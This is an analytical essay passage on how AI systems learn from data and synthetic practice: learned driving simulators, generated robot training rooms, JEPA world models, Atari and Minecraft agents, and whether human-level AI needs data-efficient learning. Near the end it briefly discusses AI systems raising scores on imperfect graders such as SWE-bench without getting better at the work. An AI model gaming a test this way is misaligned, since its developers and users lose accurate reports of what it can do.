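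Yue and colleagues (2025) found another possible limit by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. Training had apparently raised p on problems the models could already sometimes solve, without adding many new ones. This is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the models were relatively small and dated from early 2025, and AI has since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. But the result fits the formula, under which a model has almost nothing to learn from when p starts near zero.

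### Driving in a learned simulator

A mistake in a driving lesson can do much more harm than a failed software test. A recording of real traffic is also a poor way to check driving decisions, because it shows only what happened after the action the driver took. If the driver braked, a developer can't learn from the recording whether swerving would have worked.

A learned simulator is meant to show what would happen if a car acted differently than it did in a recorded drive. Developers train a network on recorded drives to predict what the car's sensors will register next, given the car's next action. They can then start from a recorded scene, have the driving model swerve, and use the network to generate the camera images that would follow. The driving model reacts to those images, the network generates the next ones, and a scoring program counts collisions and progress. If a certain near-accident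 happens once every 100,000 miles, a car would have to drive about a million miles to meet it ten times, but developers can start the simulator a second before it 10,000 times.

Waymo has built such a simulator on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive scenes. The simulator produces camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with lasers). Tesla's simulator generates video for all the car's cameras. Some AI agents learn by practising inside their own world models.

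Waymo researchers have measured how much practice in older simulators helps. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained a driving model on more than 100,000 miles of human driving and then added reinforcement learning in simulation. In the most dangerous test scenarios, it failed 38 percent less often than a model trained by imitation alone. In easy traffic, imitation alone was already good enough. The tests were also simulated, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to the road.

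LeCun's objection that simulation is never perfect has some merit here. The data-processing inequality applies to a simulator learned from recordings, as it does to any other model. If a fleet has never driven on black ice, its simulator's version of how tyres behave there will be a guess, and a driving model trained on it for a billion miles will learn to handle simulated ice that may differ from the real thing. Road miles are still needed to correct the simulator, though perhaps far fewer than it would take to train the driving model directly.

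### Robots trained in generated rooms

Robots lack a source of movement data comparable to the web text used to train language models. Recording an hour of demonstration takes at least an hour of a person's time. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and that robots still can't do complex, open-ended work, whereas a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours.

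In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) made training data for a humanoid robot without using an operator. HALO, their system at Apple, uses a model trained on human motion to generate several versions of a movement, such as walking to a chair and sitting down. It automatically checks for feet that slide or sink into the floor, and keeps the best version. It then places that movement in one of 1,000 computer-generated rooms, checks for collisions with furniture, and renders what the robot's camera would see, with varied lighting, blur and noise.

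This produced about 300 hours of data in 48 hours on 250 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or 40 processor-hours per hour of data. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per processor-hour, an hour of data would cost around $100, which may be no cheaper than paying an operator. The advantage is speed, and doubling the number of processors would halve the time.

One network learned from this data to plan the next five seconds of movement from an image and an instruction. A second network learned by trial and error in a physics simulator to carry out the plans without falling. Hu and colleagues then tested the robot in six real environments that it had never seen and that nobody had scanned.

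| Task | Success in simulation (percent) | Success in the real world (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a named object | 98 | 92 |
| Sit on a chair | 84 | 85 |
| Step sideways through a half-open door | 91 | 93 |
| Crouch under an obstacle | 95 | 100 |
| Crawl under an obstacle | 84 | 90 |
| Push a box | 93 | 88 |
| Average | 91 | 91 |

The equal averages, with 360 trials in the real world, are strong evidence that simulated practice can transfer. The tasks are narrow, though. The training set contains only ten different instructions, and for each new task a person must describe the movement and specify its key poses. In 30 trials that required the robot to combine tasks, all in a single real environment, its average success rate fell to 70 percent. Sometimes it finished crouching with its head turned away from the box it was supposed to push, and never found the box.

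The gains from adding variety also shrank. In simulation, the robot sat down successfully 43 percent of the time after training in one room, 64 percent after ten, 81 percent after 100 and 84 percent after 1,000.

*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started instead with 45 demonstrations by people controlling a simulated humanoid. The system turned these into 4,800 by varying the positions of the robot and the objects. It keeps only the versions that succeed in a physics simulation. If the robot stops slightly short of a table, the system can move the simulated table to where the robot is and try again, turning a failed attempt into a valid example. In effect, this raises p by changing the task to suit the attempt.

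A robot trained only on the simulated data completed 66.7 percent of its full tasks in the real world, 20 percentage points more than one trained on real data under matched conditions. Across five kinds of changed conditions, the method raised success from 23 to 69 percent without more real demonstrations. But generating the data was only 1.8 times as fast as collecting it on a robot, and someone first had to photograph the real scene with a phone. Simulation multiplied the human demonstrations about a hundredfold, much more than rephrasing has achieved for text, because the physics engine checks every new version.

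### What robots can do now

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots, a vision-language-action model that takes in images and instructions and produces movements. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent for taking a cup off a hook and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

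The company also demonstrated the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A second model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, but Google disclosed neither the number of trials nor how long they took, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the figure refers to single brackets and failures are independent, the robot would get through 20 in a row only 44 percent of the time. The demonstration shows that robots are close to being useful in a factory, but it doesn't show how much of the training data was synthetic.

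Adapting a model to a new robot body now takes much less data than the millions of hours already collected. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, could adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. A person needs about as long to learn to operate a robot remotely, although the model is adapting skills it already has.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could carry forward only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Across ten tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on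 an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart.

Five practice episodes are very few for reinforcement learning, so this is some of the better evidence that large models, once trained, can learn an unfamiliar job quickly. The models did best where they could reason out the answer and write a program for the movement. They did poorly at loading a dishwasher and a washing machine, which most children can do. Over 90 episodes, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

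### Where checking runs out

Machine-made trials best cover games, formal mathematics and software with good tests, because a computer can check an answer in these fields in seconds. They partly cover physical skills. Simulators handle walking and rigid objects well enough for the results to transfer to real robots, but Hu and colleagues found that their robot did worse at tasks that depend on contact. It has no sense of touch, so it can't detect whether an object is still there once the object is out of view.

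Human demonstrations can make up for some of what simulators lack. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who devised a set of hard tasks describes visiting the company Physical Intelligence. He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the company's robots did both by sight, after someone had operated a robot through each task hundreds of times. The result is impressive, but it relied on the expensive demonstrations that simulation is supposed to replace.

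Most office work has no verifier as good as a proof checker. Experts can write a list of criteria for a legal filing or a market report, and a second model can grade each attempt against it. This gives more than one bit of information per attempt, but the second model will accept some bad work, which leads to the problems described above for a verifier that is wrong 1 percent of the time.

For some work, an accurate check comes too late. A researcher's choice of project may take five years to prove right or wrong, and nobody can try 64 choices under the same conditions. Forethought notes that AI companies have abundant data on coding but much less on research taste, and suggests recording experts' screens as one way to fill such gaps. It estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job.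 These recordings would all be real data, and a learner as efficient as a person would need only a small part of them.

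## Architectures meant to learn as animals do

LeCun would rather change how machines learn than keep looking for more data. He wants a machine to learn how the world behaves mostly by watching it, then choose its actions by predicting their results, so that it needs few real trials. He has reduced the need for data through better design before. As Dina notes, he built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s. It applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so once it can detect an eye in one corner, it can detect one anywhere.

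In a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), LeCun said systems trained on language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". That claim is now too strong, given how well GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid. Fortune traces many of today's world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. LeCun's world models differ from most others in what they predict.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

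LeCun calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers a network produces to describe its input. The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2, the video model that did poorly on children's headcam recordings. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how they trained it at Meta:

1. They cut a video clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hide some of them.
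2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to produce the target representations. Training reduces the difference between the predictions and these targets.

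In symbols, training minimises

|P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|

where x is the visible part of the clip, m the positions of the hidden blocks, and y the complete clip. E is the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the copy of the encoder. The bars stand for the absolute differences, added up over the hidden blocks.

A JEPA predicts representations because much of a video is unpredictable. Suppose a pixel in a field of grass is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the next frame. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting grey (0.5), so it will be off by 0.5 every time, however much video it trains on. A JEPA's encoder can leave that pixel out of the representation, which removes the error. The network can then use more of its capacity for things it can predict, such as the path of a ball.

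But the encoder could also remove the error by leaving out everything and producing the same numbers for every clip. The predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call representation collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it with the copy E′, whose parameters slowly follow the encoder's. At each step, they might keep 99.9 percent of their old values and take 0.1 percent from the encoder. Training never adjusts the copy directly to make the targets easier to predict. Giving every clip the same numbers would still produce zero error, but in practice training doesn't reach that solution. Newer JEPAs add SIGReg, which penalizes the encoder when the representations of different inputs don't spread out like a bell curve in every direction. Identical representations have no spread, so the penalty rules them out.

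### Planning by trying out actions in the model

After this first stage, V-JEPA 2 can fill in missing parts of a video but can't predict the effects of a robot's movements. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings from the public DROID dataset. The new predictor receives the current frame, the arm's position and a movement, and predicts the representation of the next frame. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded.

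A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program samples 800 movements at random, predicts the representation each would produce, and measures how far it is from the photograph's representation. It then samples another 800 close to the best ones, and so on for ten rounds. The arm makes the best movement found, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

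Planning each movement takes 16 seconds and 8,000 predictions. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere takes 18 movements, so the robot needs about five minutes and 144,000 predictions. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. Cosmos needed four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many samples, and failed every pick-and-place attempt. Nvidia had trained it on 20 million hours of video, about 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2 was trained on. But nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot this way, so a specialist might have got better results.

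The researchers mainly compared the model with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. They tested both on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning (percent) | Octo (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
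| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on all of DROID, while V-JEPA 2's predictor trained on about 23,000. This is good evidence that a model trained on a lot of video can learn to control an arm from much less robot data. The percentages are rough because each comes from 20 trials. V-JEPA 2 even did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. The researchers also helped it by trying several camera positions until one worked and by supplying two photographs of intermediate stages for each pick-and-place task.

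The 62 hours are not far from the 20 hours LeCun says a student driver needs. But V-JEPA 2 had first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. Like pretrained language models, it learned from a great deal of general data first and then from a little data for each new skill. More video of the same kind may not help much. When Assran and colleagues increased the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one percentage point.

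### Results from AMI Labs and Meta

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, completed its first funding round in March 2026, before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its researchers have since worked on one of V-JEPA 2's main weaknesses, planning many steps ahead. Small prediction errors add up over a long plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length, so ten choices per step give 10^20 possible 20-step plans.

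*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below, using its own representation. The top level makes a rough plan for reaching the goal, and the first state in that plan becomes the target for the next level down. The bottom level chooses the movements.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way through a maze. A three-level model succeeded 73 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single-level model, and used less computation for planning. A hierarchy whose levels all shared one representation succeeded only a little more than half as often as the three-level model. The higher levels retained information about the robot's position but not its legs, which swing too fast to predict far ahead, although nobody had programmed the model to ignore them.

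French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) comments that the result, if others confirm it, means planning far ahead depends more on architecture than on data. That seems right for the maze, because the better model trained on no more data than the worse one. But the three-level model did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short. Each training example has to fit inside one recording, and higher levels need longer examples, so the model could use only 58 percent of the data.

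Zhang and colleagues also found that an encoder that learns what to leave out can discard information needed for planning. In real robot videos, the room changes between recordings but is the easiest thing to predict within each one. The encoder kept the room and discarded the robot arm, which made the resulting plans useless. To fix this, the researchers added a training task in which the model infers the robot's action from two successive representations, so those representations have to include information about the arm. With the fix, the two-level model's plans followed a human operator's movements more closely than a single-level model's did. The researchers haven't yet tested the plans on a physical robot. A similar encoder problem might explain why V-JEPA 2 learned less from children's videos than the pixel-predicting network did, but nobody has shown this.

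In a later study, posted on 29 October by LeCun and his collaborator Randall Balestriero, a small, "well-fed" model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*. This supports LeCun's view that the kind of data matters, but it doesn't show that the small model needed less data, because the 660-fold difference is in parameters.

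French Tech Journal also counts RoboJEPA as part of AMI's programme, though it comes from Meta's research laboratory, where LeCun used to work. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Of these, 6,692 hours include the robots' actions, over 100 times as much action data as V-JEPA 2 used. Given only a photograph of the desired result, the largest model grasped an object in 67 percent of trials, lifted one in 50 percent, and picked one up and placed it in 27 percent.

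The researchers found that prediction error falls predictably as training compute C increases:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

They fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. So one version of LeCun's architecture improves with scale much as language models do. Some abilities appeared only in large training runs. For example, no model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10^22 operations.

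But the published constants for real robots already put the largest run within about 3 percent of E, the error that no amount of compute would remove. Zholus and colleagues agree that their models are close to saturation on their current data and training budget. They lowered E by making the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two in the last phase of training. LeCun says the field needs this kind of improvement, which comes from changing the training task rather than adding compute.

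### Observation, action and a controller

Even with a good world model, engineers decide what the machine learns from and when. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that a model learns essentially nothing once it is in use. A toddler can learn about a new toy by banging it about, watching another child play with it, or following a parent's instructions, and can switch between these without anyone planning it. Their proposal for a machine that can also switch on its own has three parts.

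System A learns from observation, for example by predicting video. It handles large amounts of data well but can't select what data to get next, and it has trouble distinguishing causation from correlation. System B learns by acting and receiving rewards. It can discover new solutions but needs a great many trials. System A's predictions can reduce the number of trials System B needs, and System B's actions can produce more informative data for System A.

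System M, the controller, monitors signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and low energy, and selects which parts are active and where their data comes from. If a household robot keeps mispredicting how a drawer will move, System M could have System B open and close the drawer, then pass the recordings to System A. At night, System M could disconnect the cameras and motors and train both systems on memories.

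System M's rules are fixed during the machine's life, so Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding them with an outer loop that imitates evolution. A set of numbers, φ, serves as the genome and determines the starting state of all three systems. The machine lives and learns in a simulated world, a fitness function scores the whole life, and the loop adjusts φ before the next life.

According to the paper, this would require running "millions of simulated life cycles", each of which involves learning from millions of data points. That makes at least 10^12 data points. If each life were as long and rich as a child's first four years, a million lives would take 16 billion waking hours. At LeCun's rate of 2 megabytes a second, they would produce about 10^20 bytes, more than a million times the text used to train a large language model. All of this data would be synthetic by the definition used here,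 because it would come from simulators.

A real project would need much shorter lives. Dupoux and colleagues say that the method must use memory and compute considerably more efficiently, and they suggest starting with simple environments. They also point out that each life gives the outer loop only one data point. A score that showed only whether φ had improved would carry at most one bit, so a million lives could determine at most 125 kilobytes of φ. More detailed scores could determine more. But 125 kilobytes is plenty for the short list of rewards and switching rules that Marblestone thinks evolution supplied, though probably not enough for detailed knowledge of the world.

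LeCun could reply that developers would run the outer loop only once, and the resulting machine would then learn each new job from very little data. The same defence applies to pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. But pretraining mainly selects for good predictions, while the outer loop would select directly for learning well. Nobody knows whether that would produce a better learner. The paper presents a blueprint without experiments, and it describes fully autonomous systems that can learn a broad range of things as probably decades away.

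### Games learned in a few hours

A narrower version of the idea already works in games. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a world model from real play and then uses it to plan or practise. This lets it learn more from each real move.

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns each Atari game from 100,000 decisions, or a little under two hours of play at four frames per decision and 60 frames a second. Before acting, the program samples several possible moves and uses its model to predict where each would lead. It drops the less promising half, examines the rest more closely, and repeats this until one remains. As its model improves, it also revisits old games and works out what it should have done.

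On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 across the games. A few very high scores raised that average, but the median, 1.29, was also above the human level. The program started from random parameters, while the human players had years of experience with real objects and other games. Its results are the clearest counterexample to the claim that machines always need far more experience than people, although it has to learn each new game from scratch.

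It also fails badly at some games, mostly ones like Private Eye, in which points are rare and the player has to explore for a long time to earn any. The program can't use its world model to work out how to reach a reward it has never found, whereas a person who sees a key and a locked door already has a good idea of what to try. The two-hour result therefore depends on frequent rewards, which much of real life doesn't provide.

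Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025), deals with Minecraft, a much more complicated game in which getting a diamond requires a long series of steps, including collecting wood, making tools and digging for iron. The researchers trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first learned to imitate the players and then practised entirely inside the world model, with rewards for completing tasks. It did not play the real game until the researchers tested it.

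Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in this way, and it did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. But it still got a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, after training on the equivalent of five months of waking life. Another result is more encouraging for LeCun. When the researchers removed the action records from all but 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model kept most of its ability to predict what actions would do. So a machine can learn much of how a world works by watching, and needs less data to connect that knowledge with its own actions, as V-JEPA 2's success with 62 hours also suggests. But this ability isn't specific to JEPAs, since Dreamer 4 generates video.

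### Is imagined experience synthetic data?

Dreamer 4's imagined games are synthetic data, because a model produced them and the agent trained on them. Driving models that practise in learned simulators also train on synthetic data. Dupoux and colleagues want their machine to do the same, which they call learning from imagination. System M would give the other systems inputs from memory, let them simulate what might happen, and train them on the imagined attempts that succeeded. LeCun co-wrote this proposal, in which a machine generates some of its own training data, much as Musk suggested in January 2025.

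The two proposals differ in how mistakes are found. Musk's model grades its own essay, so its mistakes may never be checked against anything outside the model. An agent that imagines opening a drawer can then try to open it, and a wrong prediction becomes a new training example. Dreamer 4 did not have this check during training. Its world model had no reliable basis for predicting whatever the recordings left out, like the driving simulator with no black ice in its training data. Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse, because an agent that looks for the highest reward will tend to find situations where the world model overestimates it.

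V-JEPA 2 uses its 8,000 predictions per movement to plan what to do next. They are not training data, because they don't change the model's parameters.

Byrnes would count imagined trials in any comparison with people because, as he argued about AlphaZero, imagining takes time away from other experience. A commenter asked whether people might run huge numbers of unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which would weaken that argument. Byrnes answered that he didn't find this plausible.

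Some evidence suggests that animals replay experience quickly. Dupoux and colleagues describe studies in which rodents' brains replayed the places the animals had just visited, typically much faster than the animals had moved. This also happens in sleep, when an animal takes in little anyway, so replay doesn't always reduce its new experience. But the amount of replay may be modest. An animal that replayed its day at ten times normal speed for an hour each night would gain only ten hours of replayed experience. A program that simulated 30 moves before each real one would get 60 hours of imagined play from two hours of Atari.

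Whether to count imagined trials as well as real ones depends on the claim. LeCun uses the example of the driver and the tree to argue that a good world model avoids accidents, and only real trials matter for that. When asking whether a machine learns as efficiently as an animal, it makes more sense to include imagined trials for both. EfficientZero V2 is less impressive by that measure, though it still needs far less play than AlphaZero did.

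### Sutton, Silver and Karpathy

Like LeCun, David Silver and Richard Sutton criticize learning from human text. Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that AI will soon learn mostly from its own experience. They want agents that keep learning over months or years and get their rewards from measurable results in the world. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from people's ratings of its advice.

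Dupoux and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton's worry that a system that never interacts with its environment can't get beyond what people already know. This worry applies much better to pretraining alone than to current models, which are also trained with verifiers. Training with a verifier provides some of that interaction, and language models trained this way have already proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

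Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with where data come from, and a machine could meet their requirements while learning extremely inefficiently. One of their examples, DeepMind's formal mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and checking. Silver and Sutton are therefore closer to those who favour practice than to LeCun, who hopes for machines that learn from few trials.

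Sutton is closer to LeCun in taking animals as the model. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He also argued that imitation plays little part in how animals and infants learn. Dupoux and colleagues agree about walking, since babies roll and crawl instead of copying how adults move, but consider imitation important for many other skills.

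Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work, replied to Sutton in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He described language models as ghosts, imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents, and said their developers aren't building animals. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because of what it inherits. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining on human text as a crude replacement. Karpathy thought models might become more like animals over time, or might remain as different from them as aeroplanes are from birds and be just as useful.

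Karpathy's argument challenges both LeCun and Sutton. If text is a practical way to get the benefits of evolution, copying how a squirrel learns after birth would leave out most of what makes the squirrel competent. But his comparison doesn't explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples to learn each lasting new skill, and some founders have started companies to work on that problem.

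Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith launched Flapping Airplanes in January 2026 with $180 million to work on data-efficient training. The name plays on the same comparison, as the founders want to build an aeroplane that borrows a few features from birds, rather than a bird. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left to start Core Automation. According to early press reports, it aims to build models that keep learning in use and need 100 times less data. Both companies began with a goal and no published results, so their funding shows that investors think the gap is worth closing but gives little evidence of how to close it. A hundredfold reduction would cut 20 trillion tokens to 200 billion, which is still about 750 times as many words as an adult has encountered.

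## Whether human-level AI requires data-efficient learning

Learning from a hundredth of the data would save any AI developer a lot of money. A bolder claim is that AI will never reach human level without learning about as efficiently as people or animals do. Whether that is true depends partly on what "human level" means, and people in the debate define it differently.

### What "human level" could mean

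Some people regard efficient learning as part of what intelligence is. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, developed this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

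The less a task resembles what the system has already encountered, the higher its generalisation difficulty. Suppose two programs start with the same small amount of built-in knowledge and reach the same skill at a game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 1,000. Other things being equal, the 10-hour program scores roughly 100 times as high for that game. Chollet gives little credit for skill alone because developers can produce it by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying unlimited training data.

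Chollet's measure divides by priors, so he has to decide which parts of a person's inheritance count as priors. He counts inherited knowledge, such as the assumption that objects don't suddenly vanish, but not inherited ways of learning, because they are the intelligence he wants to measure. So if evolution gave children better ways of learning, as Marblestone and Patel suspect, those count fully toward their intelligence. If it mostly gave them knowledge about objects, the comparison should adjust for machines starting without it. Chollet admits that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective.

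If human-level AI means a system as intelligent as a person in Chollet's sense, it requires data-efficient learning by definition. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar definition in *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*. Bouchard says artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be able to "think, plan, learn, and solve problems like a human does", and lists data efficiency as one of six research problems in the way. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether so broad a notion reduces to it, which seems fair. In any case, an employer can't use a definition to work out whether a machine will be able to do a job.

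If "human-level" instead means able to do the work people do, the claim that human-level AI requires data-efficient learning is a prediction that systems that need large amounts of data will fail at some of that work, however much their developers spend.

Other people accept this meaning but think developers could train a machine for any task if they spent enough. They would call the machine human-level even if preparing it for each job cost far more than employing a person. In their view, data efficiency affects only the price, so human-level AI does not require it.

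### Tasks with no dataset

The practical case for the requirement claim goes like this:

1. Human work includes tasks that are rare, specific to one workplace, or new.
2. No large dataset exists for these tasks, and nobody can generate one.
3. A system that does human work must therefore learn these tasks from few examples.

Few people would deny that such tasks exist, but nobody has a good figure for how common they are. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says this varies by job. Bank tellers and travel agents did work so predictable that older software could take over much of it. Software engineers deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than when he was writing in June 2026.

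Even a small share of unusual tasks matters if a machine has to work alone. Suppose an employee does 20 tasks a day, each with a 5 percent chance of being unusual. A machine that can do only the usual ones would get through a day without help 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). But if all tasks take equally long, one person could handle the unusual ones for 20 such machines. The employer would have automated 95 percent of the work without having a human-level system in the strict sense.

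Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, give a general reason to expect unusual tasks. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned needs constant correction. The article also reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

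Other people's reactions can also make a familiar task new. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post, Bouchard reports that some top StarCraft II players suspected this had happened to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. Their explanation, which is only anecdotal, was that its win rate levelled off because they met it often enough to learn its weaknesses, while it learned nothing from them. Bouchard puts AlphaStar's self-play at 60,000 years. A professional playing 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so the program used more than 2,500 times as much. A program that needs this much practice could hardly adapt to a new tactic during a season.

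It is less clear that data for unusual tasks is unobtainable. Bouchard's examples are psychotherapy sessions that go unrecorded for privacy reasons, high-stakes negotiations held behind closed doors, and factory tools that hardly anyone has filmed. People do all of this work regularly and could in principle record it, so the obstacle is consent. Forethought discusses companies that refuse to share their records because the records set them apart from competitors. It expects AI developers either to pay more than the company could ever earn from its data, perhaps in shares, or to train a separate model that only that company may use. Companies might still refuse, since they may not trust the developer and their employees may resist training their own replacements.

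Recording helps much less with a job that only one person does, because Forethought's plan to record 1,000 people in each job can't work there. Forethought says AI would have to learn such a job by shadowing the person who does it, as an apprentice would, so the argument for data-efficient learning holds in this case.

Tasks that are rare for each worker may still be common overall. Suppose an accounting problem comes up once a decade at any one firm. An accountant might see it four times in a career, but a model working for 10,000 firms would see it 1,000 times a year. If the firms let the developer train on those cases, rarity is no longer much of an obstacle. Pooling cases across firms doesn't help with a task that exists at only one firm, or with one that nobody has seen yet.

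### Practice that nobody can simulate

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that better data efficiency doesn't solve the real problem, which is that the right data don't exist for most tasks. The internet contains a lot of writing about how to do things, but very few records of people doing them. Programming is the main exception, since code is both the record of the work and its product. "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second big round of investment), he writes. He compares training on how-to writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a learner thousands of times more efficient can't learn a task if it has no relevant data.

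Reed concludes that machines have to practise in the real economy. But a new employee also starts with no data about the company's customers and gets it by doing the job, and the employee needs little of it. A founder may raise money only a handful of times, so a machine in that position would have to learn from very few attempts, unless its developer could pool thousands of founders' attempts. Reed's argument therefore gives some support to the claim that human-level AI requires data-efficient learning, although he presents data efficiency as a distraction.

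Reed also rejects the reply that developers could generate the practice data. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. AI systems confined to a data centre could keep improving their scores on an imperfect test without getting better at the job. He doubts that even a perfect simulator would help with some tasks. For example, customers reveal whether they want a product only when someone offers it to them, so the data don't exist until then.

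Reed is probably right about the market for a new product, but this doesn't rule out simulated practice for the rest of the founder's work. A founder who has rehearsed a thousand imperfectly simulated meetings may need fewer real ones. The robots and driving models that learned mostly in simulation also had imperfect simulators, and some of their skills still transferred to the real world.

The last step of the practical argument, from a lack of data to a need to learn from few examples, doesn't always hold, because some new tasks require only a combination of old skills. A lawyer writing a letter about an unprecedented dispute may need only the facts and what lawyers already know. So the claim that human-level AI requires data-efficient learning applies only to work in which someone has to learn something new and has few chances to do so.

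### Spreading the cost over many uses

Patel objects to the practical case on economic grounds. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training. The student would be close to retirement before finishing, and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI developer has to train a model only once, and can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

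Suppose that teaching a model a skill costs $10 million in expert data and computing, and each use of the skill saves $10. The developer breaks even after a million uses. After a billion, the training has cost one cent per use, so its inefficiency hardly matters. But if the skill is a procedure that 20 people at one company each follow 200 times a year, it is used only 4,000 times a year, and recovering the $10 million would take 250 years. A model that needed a thousandth of the data, at a thousandth of the cost, would break even in three months.

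For common tasks, then, data efficiency matters only for cost, but for local tasks that cost can determine whether anyone automates them at all. If training a model on a company's procedure would take 250 years to pay off, nobody will do it, and the company is no better off than if the machine couldn't learn the procedure. The less data a machine needs, the rarer a task can be and still be worth automating.

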